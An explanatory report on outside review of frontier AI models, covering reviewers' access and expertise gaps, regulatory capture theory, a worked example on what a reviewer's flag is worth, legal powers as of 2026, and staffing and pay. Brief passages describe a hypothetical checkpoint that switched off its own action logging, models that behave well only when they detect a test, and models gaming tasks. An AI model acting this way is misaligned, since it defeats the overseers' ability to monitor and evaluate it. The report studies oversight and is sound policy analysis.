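# Expertise Gaps and Capture Risk for Outside Reviewers of Frontier AI

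## Who reviews frontier AI models, and what it takes to overrule a developer

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and each largely decides for itself when a model is safe enough to use and release. In an outside review, people who don't work for the developer examine a model or the safety decisions around it. Some reviewers get a few days of remote access to a model, while others work inside the company. Most only report and advise. To overrule a developer, an adverse judgement has to prevail over the developer's own decision to train, use or release a model.

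The usual case for outside review is that companies should not judge their own models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this case at length in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They add that publishing more information cannot replace review, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The usual doubt is that outsiders know too little about the models, or depend too much on the companies, for their verdicts to be credible.

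### The four kinds of reviewer

The best-known government institutes that test models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, which was called CAISI until it became CAISSI in 2026. In 2024 the two tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, assessing its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and how well its safeguards held. Smaller governments have started to do the same. New York State has launched a centre at Binghamton University whose staff will evaluate advanced systems and help review the safety plans that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

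Private nonprofit evaluators do similar work. One of them, SecureBio, tests what models can do in biology. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

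Some reviewers are commercial firms. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Accenture has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either firm's press release.

Expert panels bring together specialists who mostly hold other jobs. The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel cannot order a developer to do anything, but it can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union.

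A reviewer's legal form matters less than who picks and pays it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates outsiders whom the developer selects or pays from those independent of it, such as public bodies and the auditors they appoint. It also splits an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence. The paper compares nine auditing regimes. In US aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. The paper did not measure whether the audits worked.

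### What the developer knows

A developer's staff know much that nobody can learn by querying the finished model. They know what went into the training data, and so whether a model that did well on a test had already seen the answers. They know which training runs failed, which checkpoints (versions saved during training) misbehaved, and what engineers did about it. They have the records of internal incidents and can observe the model in daily use, across far more conversations than a tester could stage. They also know which engineers objected to a release and how managers responded.

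Little of this is public. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from published material the conditions under which a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. They want proper audits to include access to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

Outside reviewers also know some things that developers don't. A specialist in pathogens may think of a test that no one at the company would, and government staff can draw on secret intelligence. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government reviews, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

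Developers also understand their own models only in part. A model's behaviour comes from training, not from code written line by line, so engineers have to test the model to find out what they have made. AI companies told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from good enough to ensure that systems always behave as people intend. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that models now notice so much about their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said of AI models in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026): "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

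So a reviewer has to match the developer's knowledge, which is itself patchy. The gaps make that easier, but an outsider who knows only as much as the company's staff may share their mistakes.

### Four ways to arrive at a mild report

Four terms describe what can go wrong, or seem to go wrong, in a review.

- The expertise gap is the difference between what a developer's staff know about a model and what an outside reviewer can know.
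- Evidence dependence is a reviewer's reliance on material, access and explanations that the developer chooses or supplies.
- Capture is a lasting tilt of a reviewer's judgement or agenda towards the interests of the firms reviewed, whether through money, careers, information or shared outlook.
- Deference is accepting the firm's judgement in place of one's own. It can be reasonable, and it need not show capture.

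A reviewer's lack of expertise and capture by the developer are hard to tell apart from the outside. In an invented case, a developer asks a reviewer, Dr Osei, to examine a new model before release. Midway through training, one checkpoint had learned to switch off the software that logged its actions. The engineers believe they trained this out of the model. Osei reports that the model shows minor irregularities in its handling of monitoring tools, and that these give no grounds for delay.

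If Osei had the complete training logs and read the right page, but did not recognise what she was looking at when any engineer on the team would have, the problem was an expertise gap.

A reviewer may have the expertise to recognise a problem that arose in training but never learn of it, because the developer sends her only the finished model and a training summary that omits the episode. She can judge well on the evidence she has and still miss the problem. This kind of evidence dependence doesn't require bad faith, since whoever wrote the summary may honestly have thought the problem was resolved.

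Or she saw the log, understood it and thought it serious, but softened her wording because her organisation hopes to test the developer's next model. She may not have felt the pressure. After ten years among the same engineers, she may have come to find such episodes ordinary. Either would be capture if the bias lasts and would also show up in her other reports.

Or she saw the log and worried, but the engineers showed her four hundred tests of the repaired model, many more than she could have run. She deferred to them instead of trusting her hunch. Given what she knew, that may have been the sensible choice.

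It is also possible that the irregularities really were minor and Osei was right.

A reader who has only the report cannot tell which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy. Paying Osei's organisation from a public fund might help with capture, but it would not get her a log she never received. Sending her every log would not help if she could not interpret them. To detect deference, someone would have to ask her to write down her own view before she met the engineers. In real reviews the causes also overlap, because a reviewer who struggles to interpret the evidence will rely on the developer's explanations, and after years of doing so may come to share the developer's outlook.

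Some of economists' formal models of capture require no bribes, and evaluators already describe pressure of this kind. METR, a leading nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its subsidised use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", though it says it takes no other payment from them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told reporters that she hears from evaluators who feel they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her remark is secondhand. The two examples show that the incentive exists and that evaluators know about it, but not that anyone changed a finding.

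### Three tests for a reviewer

An outside reviewer needs to be able to see the relevant evidence, interpret it, and hold to an adverse finding when the developer disagrees. Stein and colleagues likewise treat access, competence and independence as separate needs, and a reviewer can easily have two without the third. For example, a university researcher with a secure post and no business with AI companies can say whatever she likes about a model, but may have access only to the public version.

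Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which rise as auditors rely less on what the company tells them. The lowest level, AAL-1, is in their view the best that anyone in AI achieves today. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and have them examine the whole company as well as its models. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also observe that developers who give outside assessors access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

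Even with full access, reviewers would still face the problem of interpreting results. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that results get less reliable as testing moves from a single model to a system to several agents working together. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research agreed that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the test setting. He also thought that evaluation findings can be very meaningful, and that there is now fairly strong and reassuring evidence that current models do not seem to be pursuing a long-term goal when they game their tasks.

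Whether reviewers stand by a finding depends on what they could lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control.

A reviewer who passes all three tests may still not change a developer's behavior. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible-AI work at Meta before founding CDT's AI Governance Lab, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The most important of these tools is the legal power to compel developers to act.

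### Who can compel a developer, as of December 2026

The European Commission has the broadest explicit powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its officials can demand documents and access to a model, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf. They can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, and can fine developers that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to NPR, the Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators but recommends that large ones do.

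In Britain AISI tests models by agreement with the developers, and no statute entitles it to one.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before sharing them more widely. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance.

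Ten days later the administration overruled a developer anyway. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order* relays Axios reporting that officials had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department then used export controls, which normally govern things like the sale of advanced chips abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

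Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and said that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow one, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. The company had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. An official gave Axios a different reason, saying that the model would stay locked until the government's own national security defences were stronger. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July. Without a published finding, an outsider cannot tell whether the government saw something that Anthropic had missed or misread what it saw. The episode shows that a government can overrule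 a developer without first establishing that it has passed the first two tests.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the American system in October as de facto licensing under a framework the administration had not published. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of state power over AI, objects in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that no one has said which agency judges a company's compliance or what counts as failure. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

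The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Some states have gone further than Washington in writing outside review into law:

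- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and others, describes the bargain: companies hold much of the expertise and so design their own safeguards, and government bodies check their claims. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. Under SB 813 a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering an AI audit, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* sets out. Neither makes a developer hire an auditor. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers, which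 Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, summarises.
- Illinois will make frontier developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, notes. The rest of its law takes effect at the start of 2027.
- New York's RAISE Act, also in force from January 2027, makes large developers register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

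Reformers disagree about how much legal requirements help. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong ones stop companies from staging tests for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT warns that organisations tend to do only the minimum the law requires, and that assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

Congress is considering several bills but has passed none of them. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would wait 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private verification bodies. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell &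 Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Gottheimer's separate bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

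## What theory says about reviewers who know less than the firm

A reviewer's legal power to block a model changes little if the reviewer always agrees with the developer. Economists and legal scholars have described several ways regulators end up doing this. Some involve money or the hope of a job, but others can arise even when everyone is honest, because the regulator knows much less than the firm.

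### What an industry wants from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and gain the most from it. A government can help a business by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. He thought an industry with influence would usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because every newcomer would claim a share of a subsidy. He estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost the public $5 billion a year, and that a grant of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well.

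Voters put up with this because finding out about it isn't worth their time. Each voter loses a little on each policy and has one vote to cover many policies. A politician who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to support a more obliging replacement.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with the railroads. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. But when he tried to predict the year states began to license occupations such as barber and lawyer, more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant.

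A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman, who revised the theory, takes a milder line, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He allows that some safety rules may do good on balance, but says they can still shut out competitors. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective more easily than small ones can. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

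Stigler's reasoning predicts that the largest frontier AI developers might welcome expensive reviews, because smaller rivals could not afford them. It doesn't explain why a reviewer would misjudge a model, because it assumes that officials know what they are giving the industry and that only voters don't.

### Why silence is worth paying for

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a monopoly firm, an agency that regulates it, and a Congress that sets the terms of payment. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Congress sees what the firm spends but can't tell an inefficient firm that tries hard from an efficient one that doesn't. Because the public needs the product, Congress has to offer terms that even an inefficient firm could accept. An efficient firm can meet the same terms with less effort, and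 economists call this gain an information rent.

The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient, which lets Congress take the rent away. The agency cannot fabricate proof, but it can hide what it has found and report that it found nothing.

Suppose the rent is worth $10 million to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $1.25 because rewarding officials indirectly is wasteful. The firm can then make silence worth up to $8 million to the agency, so Congress will hear the truth only if it makes reporting worth at least as much. In general, if the rent is R and each dollar of benefit costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, the reward for a damaging report must be at least R/(1 + λ).

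Rewards on that scale are expensive, so Congress also shrinks the rent by moving the terms for inefficient firms closer to simple cost reimbursement. Those firms then have less reason to economise, but an efficient firm gains less by posing as one of them. Nobody pays a bribe in this solution, but the threat of bribery still leaves the public with higher costs and prices.

Laffont and Tirole say that cash bribes are uncommon. More often, officials hope to work for the firm later, value their friendships there, or are glad that the industry doesn't criticise them in public. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a firm may even prefer offering a job to offering a bribe, because everyone can see whom it hires and the next regulator learns that leniency is rewarded. One reason METR gives for staying cordial with AI companies is access to unreleased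 models, which is a similar benefit.

In Laffont and Tirole's (1991) model, the only favor an agency can do for an interest group is to hide evidence from Congress. Groups that gain when Congress stays ignorant therefore have more power than groups that gain when it learns the truth. For AI, the rent would be whatever a developer earns by releasing a model that the public would have stopped had it seen the evidence. A more expert reviewer would find more such evidence and so could hide more of it. Hiring better experts without changing who rewards them could therefore make capture more tempting.

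### How a veto becomes a rubber stamp

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a theory in which no one needs to be bribed. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. For each of them, at least one project would be a disaster, so neither would pick at random. Both investigate, and each learns either everything or nothing.

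If the boss learns everything, she picks her own favourite project, whatever the subordinate wants. If she learns nothing and he proposes his favourite, she approves it, because their interests overlap to some degree and his favourite is therefore better for her, on average, than no project.

Suppose she has a 10% chance of learning the facts and he has a 90% chance. She decides 10% of the time. His proposal goes through 81% of the time, even though she could always overrule him. In the remaining 9%, neither learns the facts and nothing happens.

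Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give a subordinate more real authority, such as a boss with too many people to supervise or a decision that can't wait. They remark that outside examiners who begin work only when a thesis arrives usually have to accept it. SecureBio, which had four days to test Astra, was in much the same position.

A veto also affects what a subordinate tells the boss. A subordinate whose boss cannot overrule him always gains when she is better informed, because she may have a useful suggestion when he has none. But if she can overrule him and their interests differ enough, he may do better to keep her ignorant. A developer might therefore share its logs more readily with an adviser than with a body that can block a release. The European Commission's power to demand documents is one way to address this problem, though it helps only if officials know which documents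 to ask for.

Some bosses let a subordinate start a project but keep the right to stop it later. Stopping midway causes losses, so they do it only when the harm from continuing looks large. Withdrawing a model after release works like this, and so did the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The theory assumes that the boss shares in the gains from an ordinary project, so she would rather approve one than do nothing. This fits AI review badly, because an outside reviewer gains little from a release and may be blamed for a bad one. She might therefore refuse everything. Whether she should depends on how likely a release is to turn out badly and how much is at stake.

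### Too many documents, too much respect

Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, described how firms can keep regulators ignorant by telling them too much. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines this information overload as flooding officials with more than they can assess, so that they look less closely at the result. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it makes learning harder for the boss. A developer could give a reviewer every training log she asked for, and she could still learn nothing from them. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Moritz von Knebel adds the opposite tactic of sharing only selected evidence.

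The legal scholar James Kwak described how financial regulators came to see themselves as belonging to the same group as the bankers. In his account, cultural capture works through identifying with the firm's people, forming relationships with them, and deferring to their status. Rules about money and jobs don't address any of these. Their effects are also hard to tell apart from learning, since a reviewer will say the developer is right whether convinced by good evidence or impressed by clever colleagues.

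### What a red flag is worth

Suppose 5% of new models are unsafe to release, and a reviewer's test flags 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. All the figures in this example are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 2,000 models, the test would flag 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 380 of the 1,900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 460 flagged models are unsafe, so a flag raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 17%. If a better reviewer's test flagged 95% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, it would flag 95 of each, and a flag would raise the probability to 50%.

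Whether the reviewer should block the model also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let D be the loss from blocking a safe model and L the loss from releasing an unsafe one. If the probability that a model is unsafe is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)D from blocking it and pL from releasing it. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p is above D/(D + L).

If a wrong release is three times as bad as a wrong block, that threshold is 25%. The better reviewer should block what she flags, but the weaker reviewer should never block anything, because even after she flags a release, the probability that releasing would be wrong is only 17%. She would be right to approve whatever the developer proposed, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss.

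If a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking falls to one in 21, just under 5%, and the weaker reviewer's flag is more than enough to justify a block. Even before testing, each model's chance of being unsafe is slightly above that threshold, so a reviewer with no test would block everything. The weak test is useful mainly for clearing models, since only 20 of the 1,540 it doesn't flag are unsafe, or 1.3%.

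The table gives the total cost of mistakes over the 2,000 models, in multiples of D.

| Policy | L = 3D | L = 20D |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 300 | 2,000 |
| Block everything | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Block what the weaker test flags | 440 | 780 |
| Block what the better test flags | 110 | 195 |
| Block what the weaker test flags, on evidence the developer chose | 620 | 1,980 |

For the last row, suppose the developer chooses which model version and records the reviewer sees, and its choices cut her catch rate from 80% to 20%. She now flags unsafe models no more often than safe ones. Of the 1,600 models that pass, 80 are unsafe. That is 5%, the same as before the review, so she learns nothing from a clean result. If she doesn't know that her catch rate has fallen, she will think the risk is 1.3% and release the model. When the stakes are 20 to 1, she does more harm than a reviewer who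 blocks everything. The developer need not intend any of this, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would lower her catch rate in the same way.

In practice, reviewers seldom know their own catch rates unless someone tests them by hiding problems in models. Safety also comes in degrees, and people will disagree about D and L. But that disagreement gives a less informed reviewer one sound reason to overrule a developer. The developer bears much of the harm from a wrong block, while the public bears much of the harm from a wrong release. If the developer treats a wrong release as three times as bad as a wrong block, and the reviewer, on the public's behalf, treats it as 20 times as bad, they can agree on every fact about the model and still reach opposite decisions.

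### Refuting a claim and certifying a model

Some review tasks take much less knowledge than others. For example, if a developer claims that its safeguards always stop a model from helping to make a certain poison, one conversation in which the model helps refutes the claim. An outsider doesn't need training logs to produce that conversation, and other people can rerun it to check.

To certify that the safeguards hold, the reviewer would have to consider every way around them, including those nobody has thought of. If she makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, she can be 95% confident, by the usual statistical calculation, that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But she has learned nothing about other kinds of attempt, which an attacker could use instead.

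Developers rarely make claims as absolute as the one about poison. They tend to say that a risk is low, which a single failure doesn't refute. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way. Settling such a dispute requires knowing how serious the failure is, which brings back the expertise gap. People may also take a reviewer's failure to find a counterexample as a certificate of safety.

### Who has to prove what

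A reviewer who cannot find the evidence herself can refuse to approve a model until the developer produces it. Aghion and Tirole describe this case in a footnote, using a boss who knows that one of the projects would harm her but not which one. She can withhold approval until her subordinate shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. She has to be able to check his proof, but that is usually easier than discovering the facts herself.

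In a related result, Laffont and Tirole show that if Congress is willing to shut down inefficient firms, an efficient firm gains nothing by posing as one. It earns no rent, so it has no reason to bribe the agency overseeing it to stay silent. Similarly, a developer that must show that a model is safe before releasing it gains nothing from a reviewer who hides bad news and reports that she found no evidence either way.

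Putting the burden of proof on the developer can therefore make up for some of a reviewer's missing expertise and independence. But with the invented figures above and no test, blocking by default does less expected harm only if a wrong release is more than 19 times as bad as a wrong block. The costs of proof would also fall hardest on small developers, as Peltzman says of drug approval. And once the default is to block, a developer's rivals and opponents gain if the reviewer withholds evidence in the developer's favor. In Laffont and Tirole's example, environmentalists want a polluting firm to produce less and gain when Congress doesn't learn how efficient the firm is.

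The reviewer must also be able to tell a good proof from a bad one. A developer that has to make the case for its own model will choose favourable evidence, and the last row of the table shows how little a weak reviewer would learn from it. Aghion and Tirole's result holds only for information that the boss can verify once she has it, and much of the evidence about how a model will behave in daily use can't be verified even then.

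The default a law sets matters most when reviewers are short of time. Under Gottheimer's bill, an overloaded agency would approve models by missing its deadline, while under the MONITOR Act it would delay them.

### Alleging capture and showing it

An objection associated with Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing regulatory capture*, is that people often allege capture without proving it. Capture is hard to prove under the definition that Wei and colleagues adapt partly from Carpenter, which requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through a particular mechanism. This excludes bad decisions that no company influenced and lobbying that leads to good decisions. Von Knebel borrows Carpenter and Moss's distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, and weak capture, which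 only makes regulation less useful than it could have been.

Anyone trying to prove that an AI reviewer is captured would face the same problem as the readers of Dr Osei's mild report. When a wrong release is three times as bad as a wrong block, the honest reviewer with the weaker test approves all 2,000 models, including the 80 unsafe ones that she flagged. Someone who looked only at her approvals and the harm that followed might well call her captured. Showing otherwise would take a second reviewer with the same evidence and no ties to the developer. Von Knebel gives a short list of American examples, including Boeing's influence over its own certification, but doesn't try to separate incompetence from capture.

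Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations from AI companies and investors are sincere, because a company that wants no regulation can call any proposed rule a competitor's attempt at capture.

Wei and colleagues then interviewed people in AI policy about how they had seen companies influence it. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and four of the interviews were in Europe and Britain. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which companies influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which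 mattered most. Two members of the research team then coded the transcripts independently.

Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy in 13. Influence over academics came up in ten, information management in nine, the status of industry figures in seven, and influence over the media in seven. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared capture would lead to weak rules or none.

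Only three interviews touched on using regulation to hold back competitors, Stigler's classic case. One interviewee thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. Wagner's information overload came up once, and nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry as Kwak says they did with finance.

One of the congressional staffers said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have the statistics and can produce more, and that when you take them on, "it feels like you're just losing". A policy analyst pointed out that AI auditors attend the same events as the companies' people. Interviewees also described companies holding back information, such as OpenAI publishing fewer details about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Many thought that targeted remedies for cultural capture were largely hopeless.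 One suggested independent funding for auditors.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they warn readers not to conclude that AI policy has been captured. They counted the interviews in which a channel of influence came up after the interviewer had presented a list of channels. These counts don't measure how often companies use each channel, or whether any law would have been different without it. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union enforced any rules for general-purpose AI, and they dealt mainly with government policymaking. Interviewees can report that auditors and developers go to the same dinners, but they can't know what an auditor would have written without that contact.

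## Pay, staff and budgets on each side

An outside reviewer who cannot interpret the evidence may do best to accept the developer's word, so outside review depends heavily on whom the reviewing bodies can hire. The people best able to judge a frontier model could often help build one, so developers want to hire them too.

### What a reviewer earns

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its pay scale. Its *Expression of Interest*, a standing advert for researchers with ideas about controlling AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour, states that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance". AISI also pays 28.97% of the base, but none of the allowance, into the employee's pension. The last column below gives the calculated contribution.

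| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

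AISI competes on pay mainly through the allowance. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, which the allowance nearly doubles at Level 7. The researcher loses some of this benefit in retirement because the pension contribution isn't calculated on the full £145,000, which would make it about £42,000.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, advertised salaries of up to $503,000 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is roughly 2.6 times AISI's £145,000, which comes to about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026, also offers less than METR's maximum, at between £100,000 and £162,500 for someone who would run the institute jointly with its chief research officer. The 2.6 figure overstates the difference a little, since $503,000 is the most METR advertises and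 AISI's range covers most of its offers.

Developers can offer shares on top of a salary, but government departments and nonprofits have none to offer. Comparing salaries alone therefore understates what a researcher gives up by becoming a reviewer. The amount left out depends on the share price, which nobody knows in advance while the company is private.

The United States government has the same difficulty. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts who could test models would easily make more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also blames inflexible hiring and management rules, which put off specialists who might have accepted the pay.

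### How governments hire specialists anyway

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that open competition would not work for the people it wanted, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a new kind of exception that the Commission tried with AISI, called a class approval. AISI could appoint a small number of people without open competition, as long as the jobs were of an agreed type and the candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals, later let it make more such appointments, and has since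 offered the arrangement to other organisations.

By June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, which it calls the largest government technical team working on AI safety and security in the world. That is good evidence that the exceptions helped. However, the Commission was describing its own scheme, and it gave no figures for how much faster AISI now hires or how many candidates it still loses.

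Open competition also exists to stop officials from appointing people they already know. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that AI safety is a small field in which evaluators and developers' staff go to the same events. Appointing people quickly by interview could make it easier to hire those who already share the developers' outlook. One of the Commission's safeguards is to publish the exceptions it approves for senior posts, but most AISI researchers are more junior.

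Kratsios wants the American centre to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which are limited periods of government work. A researcher who would never accept a large pay cut for a whole career may accept one for a short time. But the centre keeps losing people who have just learned the job, and those who plan to return to a developer have a reason to avoid upsetting one.

The other substitute for pay is the work. AISI's adverts offer early access to unreleased models, a direct line to the prime minister's office, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Jobs like this do attract some people, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and became head of AI safety at the American centre. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.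 But a few well-known recruits don't show how many others turned the job down. METR offers a similar mission and far higher pay, and still cannot find enough people.

### Staff and money

The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller than AISI. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. In July, Transformer put its funding at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

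Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million, or $88 million at the same exchange rate. Published comparisons disagree because only some count the loan. Transformer counted it and found that AISI had almost six times as much money as its American counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, counted only the $10 million and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

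| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | About £66 million a year |
| CAISSI | Fewer than 70 (estimate) | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million a year from the loan |
| METR | About 35 (summer 2026) | About $71 million in commitments, secured over six months (September 2026) |

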